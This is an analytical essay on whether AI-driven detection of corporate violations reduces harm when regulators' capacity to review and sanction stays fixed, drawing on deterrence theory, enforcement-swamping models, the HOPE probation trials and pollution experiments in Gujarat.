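# When automated oversight grows faster than regulators' ability to act on it

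## How detection, review and punishment combine to deter

Regulatory enforcement means making firms follow the laws that public agencies administer. *Artificial Intelligence and Regulatory Enforcement* (Karanicolas, 2024), a draft report for a US federal advisory body, takes it to include detecting, investigating and prosecuting violations. Artificial intelligence (AI) has made detection far cheaper. Software can now scan more company filings, trading records, satellite images, websites and records of firms' own AI use than any team of inspectors could. Investigating and prosecuting still take staff, court time and money, which may not grow at all. The question is whether a regulator that detects many more violations, but can act on no more than before, reduces the harm that firms do.

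In the United States, the gap between detecting violations and being able to act on them is already widening. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices the financial markets, has a tool that looks for insider trading by comparing traders who made money with traders who lost it. But the SEC's staff has shrunk by 18%, according to PYMNTS's *SEC Staffing Levels Dip 18% Under Trump*, and an official report warned that the changes "could pose risks to the agency's ability to fulfill its mission". The federal government brought 16 lawsuits against polluters in 2025, down from 67 in 2021 and 86 in 2017, as Reilly (2026), in *Watchdog*, reported from a campaign group's count. The drop may be due more to politics than to a shortage of lawyers, but either way polluters are less likely to be sued. Some agencies also hope AI will help their own staff handle more work. PYMNTS's *Watchdogs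 Build Their Own Agents to Keep Up* (2026) describes financial regulators that have trouble hiring and are building AI agents. If those agents come to handle the first review of a case, the shortage will shift to the steps that still need an official, a hearing or a judge.

### From a violation to a collected penalty

Enforcement starts when a monitoring system or a person raises a flag, which is an unchecked notice that a firm may be in violation. An official reviews the flag. If the suspicion holds up, investigators gather proof, the regulator imposes a penalty such as a fine, and somebody collects the money. The steps after the flag are the follow-through, and a regulator's enforcement capacity is the number of cases it can carry through to a result in a given period.

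It helps to keep two probabilities apart. The detection probability is the chance that someone or something flags a violation. The sanction probability is the chance that the violation ends in a penalty or an enforced correction. Nagin, in *Deterrence*, a review of research on crime and punishment, describes the certainty of punishment as a product of conditional probabilities: apprehension given a crime, prosecution given apprehension, conviction given prosecution, and a sanction given conviction. For a regulated firm the product looks like this:

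sanction probability = P(flag, given a violation) × P(review, given a flag) × P(proof, given a review) × P(penalty, given proof) × P(collection, given a penalty)

No factor can exceed 1, so the product cannot be larger than its smallest factor. Even if a monitor flags every violator, the probability of a sanction is at most 5% when the regulator has time to review only one flag in twenty.

The factors also depend on one another. Regulators can review only a fixed number of flags a year. If the number of flags doubles, each flag's chance of review halves, which cancels the gain from increased detection.

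Suppose 1,000 of 10,000 firms are in violation, and the regulator can review 200 flags a year. Assume for now that every review of a real violator ends in a penalty that the firm pays. The old monitoring produces 200 flags with a precision of 50%, meaning that half of them are real violations. Staff review all 200 and sanction 100 firms, so the detection probability and the sanction probability are both 10%.

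Now the regulator buys an AI monitor that catches 900 of the 1,000 violators, raising the detection probability to 90%. The monitor also flags 900 lawful firms by mistake (false positives). The regulator now has 1,800 flags but can still review only 200. If staff pick flags at random, each has a one in nine chance of review, so a violator's chance of being both flagged and reviewed is 90% times one ninth, or 10%. The regulator sanctions 100 firms, as before. The other 1,600 flags join a backlog awaiting review, and 800 of them concern real violators.

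The cancellation is exact because the precision did not change. Once there are more flags than reviews, the number of sanctions equals reviews times precision, so flagging more violators increases sanctions only if it raises precision. Precision depends on how much more often the monitor flags a violator than a lawful firm. The old system flagged 10% of violators and about 1.1% of lawful firms, a ratio of nine to one. The AI monitor flags 90% and 10%, which is also nine to one. If it instead flagged 1,800 lawful firms, there would be 2,700 flags and precision would fall to a third. The same 200 reviews would then produce about 67 sanctions, a third fewer than under the old system, even though the AI monitor flags nine times as many violators.

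Triage, or deciding which flags staff review first, can still make the investment worthwhile. Most monitoring systems can score each flag. If staff review the 200 highest-scoring flags and 90% are real violations, they sanction 180 firms and the sanction probability rises to 18%. Even perfect ranking could not raise it above 20%, because staff can review only 200 of the 1,000 violators.

### When a violation pays

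Whether 10% or 18% makes any difference depends on the money at stake. The usual way to work this out comes from an essay by the economist Gary Becker, first published in 1968. *Crime and Punishment* (Becker, 1974) assumes that a person commits an offence if its expected utility exceeds what the same time and resources would bring elsewhere. Write Y for the income from the offence, f for the money value of the punishment and p for the probability of conviction. The expected utility is then pU(Y − f) + (1 − p)U(Y), where U turns money into utility. A risk-neutral firm therefore commits a violation if its gain exceeds the sanction probability times the penalty.

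Becker defined p as the share of all offences that end in a conviction, so it is the probability of a sanction. The probability of detection does not appear in the deterrence condition and matters only so far as it raises p. Later theory often blurs this distinction. *Data-Driven Monitoring and Deterrence in a Changing Environment*, a 2024 paper, puts the probability needed for deterrence at the gain divided by the penalty, but its model assumes that detection always leads to the penalty.

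If a violation earns a firm 50,000 and the fine is 400,000, violating is profitable on average only when the probability of being fined is below 12.5% (50,000 / 400,000).

| Monitoring and review | Flags | Precision of reviewed flags | Sanctions | Sanction probability | Expected fine | Firm's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old monitoring, all flags reviewed | 200 | 50% | 100 | 10% | 40,000 | Violate |
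| AI monitor, 900 false positives, random review | 1,800 | 50% | 100 | 10% | 40,000 | Violate |
| AI monitor, 1,800 false positives, random review | 2,700 | 33% | 67 | 6.7% | about 27,000 | Violate |
| AI monitor, 900 false positives, best-ranked 200 reviewed | 1,800 | 90% | 180 | 18% | 72,000 | Comply |

Under the old system, a 25% increase in the number of reviews, in precision or in the fine would each be enough to bring the firm to the threshold of complying. A ninefold increase in detection, with precision and reviews unchanged, would not change its incentive to comply.

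The example omits several important factors. Real firms differ in what they gain, so they would not all switch at 12.5%. They also count legal fees, lost reputation and the cost of putting things right, and they act on the sanction probability they believe in, which may be far from the true one. The table also doesn't show how behaviour changes over time. Firms may respond to a weak regulator by violating more, which lowers each one's chance of punishment and encourages more violations (enforcement swamping). They may also respond to a sanction with a redesign, a change to the practice that keeps the harm but that the regulator must detect anew.

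Becker's analysis supports raising fines when capacity is short, because catching offenders costs money while a fine only transfers it. If offenders are indifferent to risk, society does best to push p close to zero and make f very large. In the example, a regulator that sanctioned only 1% of violators could deter them all with any fine above five million. Becker noted one difficulty, that judges and juries may refuse to convict when the punishment looks excessive. A firm also cannot pay more than it owns, and enormous fines are dangerous when a monitor produces many false positives, since some of the firms that pay them may be innocent. *Increasing the Certainty of Punishment*, a January 2026 Arnold Ventures policy brief on crime, argues, contrary to Becker, that modest sanctions that are swift and predictable are likely to be far more cost-effective than severe ones that are rarely imposed.

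### Better ranking or more reviews

Ranking also appears to help in real inspections. The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) is responsible for about 8 million workplaces and can visit fewer than 1% of them, according to Conversable Economist's *Improving Regulatory Targeting* (2024). One OSHA programme allocated some of its inspections at random, which allowed Johnson, Levine and Toffel to measure their effect in *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (2023). On average, each inspection led to 2.4 fewer serious injuries over the next five years, a drop of 9%. The researchers then used machine learning to estimate where inspections would have prevented the most injuries, and concluded that OSHA could have averted up to twice as many by inspecting those sites instead. OSHA has not tested this alternative, but the estimate is based on injuries rather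 than flags. In The Regulatory Review's *Making Workplaces Safer Through Machine Learning* (2024), the same researchers did not expect the shortage of resources to ease soon, which makes the choice of sites more important.

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) got a similar result in a pilot with the University of Chicago. Karanicolas reports that using a model to pick which facilities to inspect improved the detection of hazardous-waste violations by 47%. If the precision of the example's 200 reviews improved by as much, sanctions would rise from 100 to 147 and the probability of a sanction would rise to 14.7%, enough to make compliance the better choice.

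Hiring more reviewers may still be a better use of money than improving prediction. *The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off*, a 2025 study of how agencies find the people who most need help, compares a small increase in screening capacity with a small improvement in prediction. It finds that expanding capacity can help much more when capacity is very small, and that better prediction helps mainly where accuracy is still poor. These results may not carry over to penalties, since *The Relative Value of Prediction in Algorithmic Decision Making*, a 2023 paper, limits its similar results to cases where the agency provides a benefit. Still, the example suggests the same conclusion. After staff review the 200 best flags, 720 violators remain among the other 1,600, so even a reviewer who picked from those at random would find a real violation 45% of the time.

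Real violations that reviewers find often go unpenalized, though the example has so far assumed that all of them are punished. Rossi and Parkin (2026), in *What I'm Interested in is Something that Violates the Law*, interviewed nine people who work in or alongside European regulators on deceptive website design. They found that regulators must choose comparatively few cases from the whole internet, and that a detection tool is of little use to them unless it connects what it finds to a breach of a particular legal provision. If four in ten of the example's 180 well-ranked cases failed because that connection could not be proved, 108 sanctions would remain. The sanction probability would be 10.8%, and the expected gain from violating would again exceed the expected penalty. Technical work on AI oversight tends not to cover what happens after detection. For example, *How to Catch a GPU* (2026),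 on verifying international AI agreements, does not specify the response to a detected violation.

### Certainty against severity

Under Becker's condition, doubling the probability of a sanction deters a risk-neutral firm as much as doubling the penalty. Criminologists have long doubted that the two are interchangeable. Cesare Beccaria argued in the eighteenth century that a moderate but certain punishment impresses people more than a harsh but uncertain one, and most modern research partly supports him.

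Nagin finds five studies of imprisonment convincing, and they give little support to the idea that harsher sentences deter more crime. California's "three strikes" law, which threatens a very long sentence for a third serious felony, lowered arrests by about 20% among people with two strikes, but its cost probably far exceeded the benefit. Longer federal sentences for gun crimes in Richmond, Virginia, had no apparent effect. Two studies found no convincing evidence that young people offend less once they reach the age at which adult courts handle their cases. In the fifth study, an experiment on unpaid court fines, the imminent threat of a short spell in jail made people pay. Nagin concludes that severity has diminishing returns, so adding years to an already long sentence does little to deter crime, while a short, near-certain sentence can do a lot.

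The evidence on policing is much stronger. Crime falls when there are more officers, and in one randomised experiment, doubling patrols at trouble spots cut crime calls by 6% to 13%. Much of this effect comes from officers whose visible presence prevents offences, which Nagin calls the sentinel role.

Nagin's evidence almost exclusively concerns apprehension, so he restates the old principle more narrowly, saying that the certainty of apprehension deters and that the later stages remain largely untested. This limits what the evidence implies for AI monitoring, even though a monitor raises the chance of being caught. An arrest hurts in itself, through shame, lost standing and trouble with employers, whatever a court does afterwards. A flag in a regulator's database does a firm no harm, and the firm may never learn of it. As Nagin says of the unpaid fines, certainty has to end in a distasteful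 consequence in order to deter. He also recounts that when the German occupiers arrested Denmark's whole police force in September 1944, robbery rose sharply but crimes like fraud were less affected. That is a small warning for AI monitoring, because most corporate violations look more like fraud than robbery.

Other reviews mostly agree on the ranking. A review published by NSI (2024) on how people perceive risk ranks the likelihood of punishment first, its speed second and its severity last. In *Getting Deterrence Right*, Mears and Stafford (2025) object that researchers usually study certainty by itself, although every punishment also has some severity and speed. They argue that the three interact, and that harsher penalties may have almost no effect while certainty is low. They also think it remains unclear under what conditions legal punishment deters at all.

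The newest evidence suggests that harsher penalties can deter when the rest of the enforcement process works. In July 2022 the Australian state of Queensland sharply raised its speeding fines. Speed cameras there lead to automated penalties, which are issued to the vehicle's registered owner under a preset rule, without a case-by-case decision. *Sanctions, Evasion, and Deterrence* (Gauriot and Wisniewska, 2026) compares drivers caught by fixed cameras just before and just after the change. Among drivers 11 or 12 km/h over the limit, whose penalty points also rose from one to three, reoffending fell by 4.6 percentage points, or 13%. The paper finds no comparable effect where only the fine rose. Drivers can lose their licence after twelve points in three years, so those who received the extra points now risked losing it at the fourth such offence instead of the twelfth.

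That result does not quite isolate the effect of the points, because the fine for the same drivers more than doubled, from 183 to 431 Australian dollars, while other fines in the study rose by roughly 40% to 70%. It also covers only people who had already received a penalty, so it provides little evidence about those who had not. But it fits with earlier work that Gauriot and Wisniewska cite, in which getting a speeding ticket had a large effect on later speeding and a higher fine added little. For regulators, the kind of penalty probably matters as well as its size, and a threat to a firm's licence may deter more than a larger fine.

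There is less research on companies, and its findings are less clear. *What Works?* (Schell-Busey et al., 2016) pooled 58 studies of corporate crime. Among single measures, only regulatory policy had a significant deterrent effect on companies, and even that effect was inconsistent across studies. Combinations of measures did deter consistently. One explanation for the weak results is that punishment has been too rare for companies to take notice. *How to Punish a Corporation* cites some evidence that deterrence fails when the certainty of punishment falls below a threshold, and warns that inspections are necessary but not sufficient. US environmental prosecutions fit this explanation. In *The Weak Probability of Punishment for Environmental Offenses*, Lynch, Barrett and colleagues estimated the chance of a federal criminal case from 1983 to 2013 and found it so low that they doubted whether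 the cases could deter anyone.

### Detection without more sanctions

By the reasoning above, extra detection can help by improving precision or ranking. It might also reduce harm in other ways, even if the number of sanctions stays the same. Becker's condition does not guarantee that any of these will work, so each needs to be tested against regulators' experience.

Flags can lead firms to correct themselves without a review. A regulator that can review only 200 flags can still write to all 1,800 flagged firms at almost no cost. Some of the 900 violators among them may not have known that they were breaking a rule, and others may conclude that the regulator is now watching them in particular. If one in five corrected the problem, 180 violations would end, as many as the regulator would sanction by reviewing the 200 highest-ranked flags. This effect may not last. Mears and Stafford point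 out that deterrence research has tended to overlook how people learn from avoiding punishment as well as from suffering it. A firm that ignores the letter and hears nothing more may learn that it can ignore the next one.

Publicity could also deter firms. If the regulator publishes its flags, customers, investors and journalists may penalize firms that it has no staff to pursue, much as an arrest damages a person's standing before any trial. Precision matters a great deal here, because in the example half the firms on the published list would have broken no law.

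Finally, most major US environmental laws allow citizens to sue polluters when they think federal enforcement is inadequate, and public data on violations could provide evidence for these suits. But SEJ's *EPA Enforcement Falls to Record Low Under Trump 2.0* reports that environmental groups already feel pressure from their supporters to file more suits, and that this demand is straining their staff.

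## Models of firms that respond to an overstretched regulator

The worked example above held the number of violators at 1,000 whatever the regulator did. Scholars have modelled the two reactions it left out, enforcement swamping and redesign, and in both models a regulator can detect more violations without reducing harm.

### One regulator, two stable states

In *When Brute Force Fails*, a study of crime control for the US Department of Justice, the policy scholar Kleiman (2005) imagines 1,000 commuters who care only about money. Each can pay 10 dollars a day to park legally, or park in a lot meant for shoppers and risk a 30-dollar ticket. The only ticket-writer can issue at most 100 tickets a day.

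If all 1,000 park illegally, each has a one in ten chance of a ticket. Illegal parking then costs 3 dollars a day on average, so nobody has a reason to pay 10 to park legally. If all 1,000 park legally, a single commuter who breaks the rule is certain to get a ticket and loses 30 dollars to save 10. Both outcomes are Nash equilibria, meaning that nobody could do better by changing only their own choice. So with the same fine and the same ticket-writer, the lot can stay full of illegal parkers or free of them.

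The tipping point is 300 illegal parkers. With that many, the risk of a ticket is one in three and the expected cost is 10 dollars, the same as parking legally. Below 300 the risk rises, so the remaining violators have reason to stop. Above 300 the risk falls and more commuters have reason to park illegally, an effect called enforcement swamping.

The car park result holds more generally. Bond and Hagerty (2009), in *Preventing crime waves*, find that multiple equilibria arise naturally whenever an authority fixes its enforcement resources in advance and cannot adjust them afterwards.

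The regulator from the worked example can get stuck in the same way. Suppose all 10,000 of its firms, not just 1,000, would gain 50,000 from a violation, so each violates whenever the sanction probability is below 12.5%. The old monitoring flagged only 10% of violators, so even a lone violator faced at most a 10% risk of sanction, and every firm would violate.

The AI monitor flags 90% of violators and 10% of lawful firms. If all 10,000 firms comply, it still raises 1,000 flags, all false positives, and staff review 200 of them. A lone violator would have a 90% chance of being flagged and then a one in five chance of being reviewed. Its overall risk would be 18%, so it does better to comply. With 1,000 violators the risk is 10%, as before, and with 10,000 it is 2%. The tipping point is 550 violators, above which firms do better to violate.

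Better detection has made a low-violation state possible where none existed, but it has not brought violations down to that level. With 1,000 violators, the regulator needs just over 250 reviews a year to get there, instead of 200. If it waits until all 10,000 firms violate, it needs more than 1,250. Once violations have fallen, 200 reviews a year are enough to keep them low.

Kleiman's *Positive feedback and strategic enforcement* (2009), which summarizes *The Dynamics of Deterrence*, a paper he wrote with Beau Kilmer, concludes that a temporary increase in capacity can have a lasting effect, and that more capacity can lead to less punishment. In its car park example, four ticket-writers would raise the risk of a ticket to 40% and the expected cost to 12 dollars. Once 200 commuters stopped breaking the rules, the other 800 would face a 50% risk, and the process would continue until one ticket-writer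 was enough.

However, fines might rise from 3,000 to as much as 12,000 dollars a day before they fell, and Kleiman warns that a strategy can look disastrous at first and still succeed with persistence. Once violations were low, staff in the regulator's version would spend the year reviewing 200 innocent firms and sanction nobody. A legislature that judged the agency by its penalties might well cut the budget, and violations could return.

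### Concentrating on one group at a time

Kleiman also asks what an authority can do if it cannot hire anyone. Giving every violator the same chance of punishment will not work, because that chance is too low to deter any of them. He proposes dynamic concentration, in which the authority announces a priority group, punishes every violation in that group, and moves on to the next group once the first complies.

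His smallest example has two people, Al and Bob. Complying costs each of them 10 dollars, the penalty is 15, and the authority can punish only one violation per round. If both violate, each expects to lose only 7.50, so both do. Now the authority announces that if both violate, it will punish Al. Al would be certain to lose 15 dollars by violating, so he complies. Bob is then the only possible violator and would be certain to be punished, so he complies too, and the authority has neither punished anyone nor added capacity.

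In the car park, the ticket-writer starts with the first 100 spaces and tickets commuters who park there every time. As they stop parking there, the ticket-writer extends the zone until it covers the whole lot. Any order of priority works so long as the people who come first know it.

The same method would work for the regulator with its AI monitor, though it gets harder as more firms comply. If all 10,000 firms violate and staff review only flags from a named group of 1,000, the group's risk rises from 2% to 20%, well above the 12.5% at which firms do better by complying. The regulator can then add further groups. But firms that now comply still generate false positives, and staff must keep reviewing some of those flags or the firms will start violating again. When 6,000 firms comply, adding another 1,000 at once would give a risk of only 12%, so the groups have to shrink, to about 600 by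 the end. The old monitoring could not have supported this method, since it missed 90% of violations even within a small group.

Announcements speed the process up, because firms respond to the risk they perceive. Kleiman suggests posting signs before the extra tickets begin, and calculates that if 90% of commuters believed the threat, the original ticket-writer could enforce it on the rest. He also warns that declaring the whole lot a zero-tolerance zone when the authority can ticket only 10% of the cars would damage its credibility, and every later threat would take more enforcement to carry out. Writing to all 1,800 flagged firms would likewise be a bluff unless enough of them corrected themselves for the regulator to deal with the rest.

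Dynamic concentration also requires a public agency to deliberately treat similar violators differently. Firms in the priority group could object that competitors are doing the same thing without being punished, and the agency would need a defensible reason for the order in which it targets firms, such as the size of the harm.

### The HOPE probation trials

The best-known test of these ideas involves people on probation, who serve a sentence in the community under conditions such as staying off drugs. Hawaii's Opportunity Probation with Enforcement (HOPE) began in 2004, when Judge Steven Alm enrolled about three dozen offenders. Before HOPE, according to *Managing Drug Involved Probationers with Swift and Certain Sanctions* (Hawken and Kleiman, 2009), drug tests were infrequent and sanctions were rare and slow, but a sanction could mean months or years in prison.

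Under HOPE, a judge first gives each probationer a clear warning, and random drug tests follow. Every positive test or missed appointment leads to an immediate arrest and usually a few days in jail. Probationers see the judge again only if they break a rule, which saves court time.

To evaluate the programme, Hawken and Kleiman compared high-risk probationers in the pilot with a similar group outside it, and summarised a randomised trial among ordinary probationers. In both, HOPE participants had far fewer positive drug tests and missed appointments, and police arrested fewer of them. They spent about a third as many days in prison on revocations or new convictions. In the randomised trial, the National Institute of Justice, the research arm of the US Department of Justice, reported sentences averaging 138 days for HOPE participants and 267 for the others. Judges at first imposed jail terms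 of different lengths, but their sentences became more similar after they learned that longer terms did not reduce later violations. Court staff reported heavier workloads. Kleiman had long advocated the principles behind the programme, which made independent replication more important.

The replication found that HOPE offered no advantage over ordinary probation. The National Institute of Justice's *Rigorous Multi-Site Evaluation Finds HOPE Probation Model Offers No Advantage* (2018) describes a trial in counties in Arkansas, Massachusetts, Oregon and Texas, where researchers randomly assigned 1,504 people to one or the other.

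| Outcome | HOPE | Ordinary probation |
|---|---|---|
| Missed a probation visit | 30% | 44% |
| Failed to pay fees and fines | 11% | 18% |
| Had at least one recorded violation | 89% | 82% |
| New arrest | 40% | 44% |
| Probation revoked | 25% | 22% |
| New conviction | 28% | 26% |

The researchers found no difference in arrests, revocations or convictions, the outcomes that mattered most. CrimeSolutions, a federal site that rates crime programmes, notes that HOPE participants had more new convictions per person, 0.50 against 0.3. *Evaluation of the Honest Opportunity Probation With Enforcement Demonstration Field Experiment* (2018) rates the implementation as good to excellent, so poor execution does not explain the result. It also reports that median costs over six months were significantly higher under HOPE.

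*Outcome Findings from the HOPE Demonstration Field Experiment* (2016) also reports that a 76-month follow-up of the Hawaiian participants showed smaller effects than the first evaluation, and that a randomised trial in Delaware found no benefit. The replication's researchers thought the approach's value depended on how good ordinary probation already was in a given place, and did not conclude that agencies should abandon it.

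These trials tested swift and certain punishment of individuals much more than they tested swamping. The four counties gave HOPE extra drug tests and warrants, so they did not test whether an agency with fixed capacity can free up staff by bringing one group under control and moving to the next. The replication does suggest that close monitoring improves the behaviour it covers, such as turning up and paying, without necessarily improving other behaviour. It also recorded more violations in the HOPE group, 3,770 against 3,134, perhaps because more testing found more of them. A regulator that expands its monitoring should expect a similar rise, which by itself would be weak evidence that firms were behaving worse.

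### A game in which the firm can redesign

Firms have more options than a commuter, who can only park legally or illegally, and simple models of inspection often leave those options out. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) considers an auditor who inspects 8 of a company's 20 controls and spots a deficiency in an inspected control 80% of the time. The chance of catching a given deficiency is 32% in one audit and 68.6% over three annual audits. The text recommends automated checks because they raise the detection rate at almost no extra cost. But the three-year figure assumes that the deficiency stays in the same form, and the calculation leaves out what happens after detection.

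*Adaptive Enforcement with AI-Augmented Monitoring* (Jin, Sokol and Wagman, 2026) models a game between a regulator and one regulated firm. The regulator first commits to a detection technology, and the firm then decides whether to engage in harmful conduct. If the regulator detects and sanctions that conduct, the firm can either stop or pay a redesign cost and continue with a version that the regulator has to detect again. Sanctions are bounded, so the regulator cannot end the game by threatening a ruinous fine.

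Jin and colleagues find three Markov perfect equilibria, in which each side's strategy depends only on the current situation and is always its best response to the other's. Under full compliance, the firm never starts the harmful conduct. Under harm until recognition, it continues the conduct until the regulator catches it, then stops. Under persistent redesign, it accepts each sanction as a normal part of business, changes the practice and continues the harm. AI monitoring can move the firm from persistent redesign to harm until recognition, but only if the regulator's investment crosses a threshold. Below the threshold, more monitoring can add to the regulator's workload without reducing total harm.

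A toy example, with made-up numbers and a set-up that is not the paper's own, shows how such a threshold can arise. A firm earns 10,000 a month from a harmful practice. Each sanction costs it 50,000, and so does a redesign, which takes no time. Interest does not matter, and for now every detected violation leads to a sanction.

If the chance of a sanction is 5% a month, the practice runs for 20 months on average and earns 200,000. The firm starts the practice if those earnings exceed the sanction. After a sanction, it redesigns if the next round's earnings will exceed the combined cost of the sanction and the redesign.

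| Monthly chance of a sanction | Average months before a sanction | Earnings in that time | Left after the sanction | Left after sanction and redesign | What the firm does |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20 | 200,000 | 150,000 | 100,000 | Redesigns every time |
| 9% | 11 | 111,000 | 61,000 | 11,000 | Redesigns every time |
| 12.5% | 8 | 80,000 | 30,000 | −20,000 | Violates once, then stops |
| 25% | 4 | 40,000 | −10,000 | −60,000 | Complies |

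Raising the monthly chance of a sanction from 5% to 9% increases sanctions from about 0.6 to 1.1 per firm per year. Staff have 80% more cases to handle, but the firm still does harm every month. An agency that judged its work by the number of penalties would count this as a large improvement. The smaller increase from 9% to 12.5% crosses the 10% threshold, and the harm ends after eight months on average. Full compliance requires a monthly chance of 20%.

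This makes cautious investment risky. An agency that buys a modest AI system, sees no fall in harm and cancels the project may have stopped just short of the threshold at which it would have worked. An agency far below its threshold could just as easily keep adding software for years without reducing harm. The threshold depends on how much the firm earns and how much it costs the firm to redesign, and firms have good reason to keep both private.

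### Firms with AI and regulators short of reviewers

Firms can also use AI, and Jin and colleagues find that the regulator's deterrence threshold rises when a firm adopts it to lower its redesign cost. If software cuts the toy firm's redesign cost from 50,000 to 12,500, the threshold rises from 10% to 16%. A 12.5% monthly chance of a sanction, which used to be enough, would no longer stop the firm from redesigning persistently. If redesign were free, the threshold would be 20%, the same monthly chance that stops the firm from starting at all.

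Their companion article on competition law, *Adaptive Antitrust Agency Enforcement and the Use of AI*, separates detection from recognition, which is learning that a new pattern of conduct does the same harm as an old one. Firms can use algorithms to change the technical form of collusion or exclusion while keeping prices just as high. How well enforcement works then depends on how quickly the agency learns the new pattern. In the toy example, a regulator with a 5% monthly chance of catching the original practice could still stop redesign if it caught the next version more than twice as fast. Faster learning can therefore substitute for more investment in general monitoring.

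The toy example has so far assumed that every detected violation leads to a sanction. Jin and colleagues add that congestion is especially severe when AI flags need human review and there isn't enough capacity to review them all, and that the false positive rate then matters as much as the intensity of detection. Suppose 100 firms use the harmful practice, 1,000 firms are lawful, and staff can review 24 flags a month. The monitor flags 30% of violators each month.

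If the monitor also flags 3% of lawful firms, there are 60 flags and staff review 40% of them. A violator's monthly chance of a sanction is then 12%, and violators stop once they have paid. If the monitor flags 6% of lawful firms, there are 90 flags, the chance falls to 8%, and the same firms redesign indefinitely. As in the earlier worked example, a more sensitive monitor would not help if its false positives rose in proportion.

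### How well the assumptions hold

The game has only one firm, so it leaves out swamping, even though swamping and redesign make each other worse. In the last example, with a 6% false positive rate, a violator faces an 8% monthly chance of a sanction when 100 firms violate. If very few did, staff would have fewer flags to get through, the chance would be about 12%, and firms would stop after one sanction. With the same regulator and software, firms could either keep redesigning or stop the harm, depending on whether more than 40 of them were violating. A single-firm model fits best where one dominant company is the target and its case has a dedicated team.

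The results depend heavily on the assumption that the regulator commits in advance. *Inspection and crime prevention* (2013) sets out the standard inspection game, where neither side commits. An inspector who is sure the firm will comply would rather save the cost of inspecting, and a firm that is sure it won't be inspected would rather violate. No predictable pair of choices is stable, so both inspection and violation occur some of the time. In the model in *Data-Driven Monitoring and Deterrence in a Changing Environment*, discussed above, a regulator that can commit can deter every infraction by monitoring just above the deterrence threshold, while one that cannot commit has to respond to whatever infraction rate it expects.

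*Dynamic Monitoring* (Che, Kim and Mierendorff, 2026), a more recent version of that work, offers a partial solution. It shows that a regulator that wants data for future decisions keeps monitoring when it would otherwise relax, which lowers the infraction rate. This could be a reason for an agency to review some flags at random to learn from them.

An agency can commit to software more easily than to staff. A purchased system will probably stay in use for years, but a new government can cut the people who act on its output in a single budget, as the staff losses at the SEC suggest. Competition authorities have already invested in software. *Computational Antitrust*, Network Law Review's survey of 25 agencies, found that tools to detect bid-rigging were the most common specific application.

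Firms may also not know how much capacity the regulator has, and may infer it from experience. *Audit Silence and the Capacity Trap* (Lukyanov, 2025) models a firm that cannot tell whether its inspector is functioning or constrained. A constrained inspector can audit only rarely. A functioning one chooses its level of effort, but audits more often than a constrained one even when that effort is low. Each period without an audit makes the firm more confident that the inspector is constrained.

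Suppose, for illustration, that a constrained inspector audits 5% of the time, a functioning inspector working at full effort audits 40% of the time, and the firm thinks the two are equally likely. It then puts the chance of an audit at 22.5%. After three periods without an audit, its estimate falls to 12%, and after five to 8%. Lukyanov proves that a long enough run of missed audits leads every firm that is not strongly committed to compliance to violate, even though every functioning inspector is by then making its maximum effort. He calls this a capacity trap. A clean audit can break the run, because it shows that the inspector can act.

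The run may have to be very long if firms are patient, and the model assumes that a finding ends the relationship, as when an agency revokes a licence. Still, it identifies a harm from a backlog that is absent from the simpler models. Firms that find out a monitor flagged them and nobody followed up learn something about the regulator's capacity. Lukyanov also finds that, at the same average audit rate, firms' expectations hold up better when the weakest inspectors audit a little more often and the strongest a little less. That favours a guaranteed minimum of reviews over occasional bursts.

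Capped sanctions are the most realistic of the three assumptions, since statutes set maximum fines. The risk of fining innocent firms is another reason for a cap. *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (2026) models a screening system that applicants may cheat and audits that can wrongly flag honest applicants. In the model, a company that does not bear the harm of false accusations prefers severe penalties and few audits. A planner who counts that harm audits more and sets milder penalties, but stops adding audits once there are enough to deter cheating, because further audits would only put more honest applicants at risk.

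A cap can be less restrictive if the law treats a redesign as a repeat offence. In the toy example, at the lowest monthly chance of 5%, a fine of more than 150,000 for the second version would make redesign unprofitable, even with the first fine still at 50,000. It may be difficult to prove that the new practice continues the old one, which is again a problem of recognition.

The companion article predicts the pattern of redesign well beyond competition cases, in phishing, robocalls and investment scams, where the conduct is more clearly illegal and evasion is common. Those markets probably suffer from swamping as well, because redesign is cheap and there are many offenders. The article argues that slow case-by-case enforcement does not automatically justify broad rules in advance, and that agencies should adapt faster instead. This argument is weakest where redesign is nearly free, because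 even a quick agency is always sanctioning the previous version.

Redesigning to avoid detection is much harder when a monitor measures the harm itself. If a website replaces one misleading button with another, software trained on the old design may miss the new one. But if a factory changes its production process and still emits smoke, a sensor in the chimney will detect it unless someone tampers with the sensor.

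## Factory emissions in Gujarat: three experiments with one regulator

The Gujarat Pollution Control Board (GPCB), a state regulator in India, ran three field experiments with a team of economists that help show whether readings from sensors in factory chimneys lead to less smoke. Each experiment randomly assigned factories to different kinds of oversight. The GPCB first doubled its inspections, then had factories send it live readings from their chimneys, and finally linked such readings to pollution permits and preset fines. Only the permits and fines clearly reduced pollution.

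Factories in Gujarat must install equipment such as filters and scrubbers, and most may release no more than 150 milligrams of particulate matter (dust and soot) per cubic metre of gas. Inspectors enforce the limit by visiting factories and sampling the gas in their chimneys. According to a policy brief by Greenstone (2013), the possible penalties are warnings, fines, closure, and disconnection of water and electricity.

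### Twice as many inspections

*The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) covered 960 plants, according to a summary of the same name by J-PAL, the research network that ran the trial. The Gujarat Pollution Control Board (GPCB) doubled the inspection rate for a treatment group and had to assign the extra visits at random. Inspectors visited the treated plants, and cited them for violations, more than twice as often as the others, but compliance rose only slightly.

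Most plants had the required devices, and running them would have cut pollution sharply, according to Microeconomic Insights' *More Precise Regulation can Lower Pollution in India*. A shortage of equipment therefore does not explain why the improvement was small. The improvement came mainly from firms that would otherwise have been just above the limit.

The likelier explanation is the way the GPCB punished violations. According to Greenstone's brief, the GPCB reserved closure and disconnection almost exclusively for the plants furthest above the standard. A plant moderately over the limit could expect little more than a citation, however often inspectors came. The worst polluters risked these penalties, but the GPCB often knew about them already, and the random visits found fewer of them than the GPCB's own inspections did.

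A hypothetical example shows how little random visits add under such a policy. Suppose a district has 100 plants, of which five are extreme polluters and 45 are slightly over the limit. The regulator makes 100 visits a year, half of them to the five worst plants, and closes only extreme polluters. If it adds one random visit to each plant, only five of the 100 new visits go to plants that could face closure, and those plants already had ten visits each. The 45 plants slightly over the limit receive more citations but still have no chance of a serious penalty.

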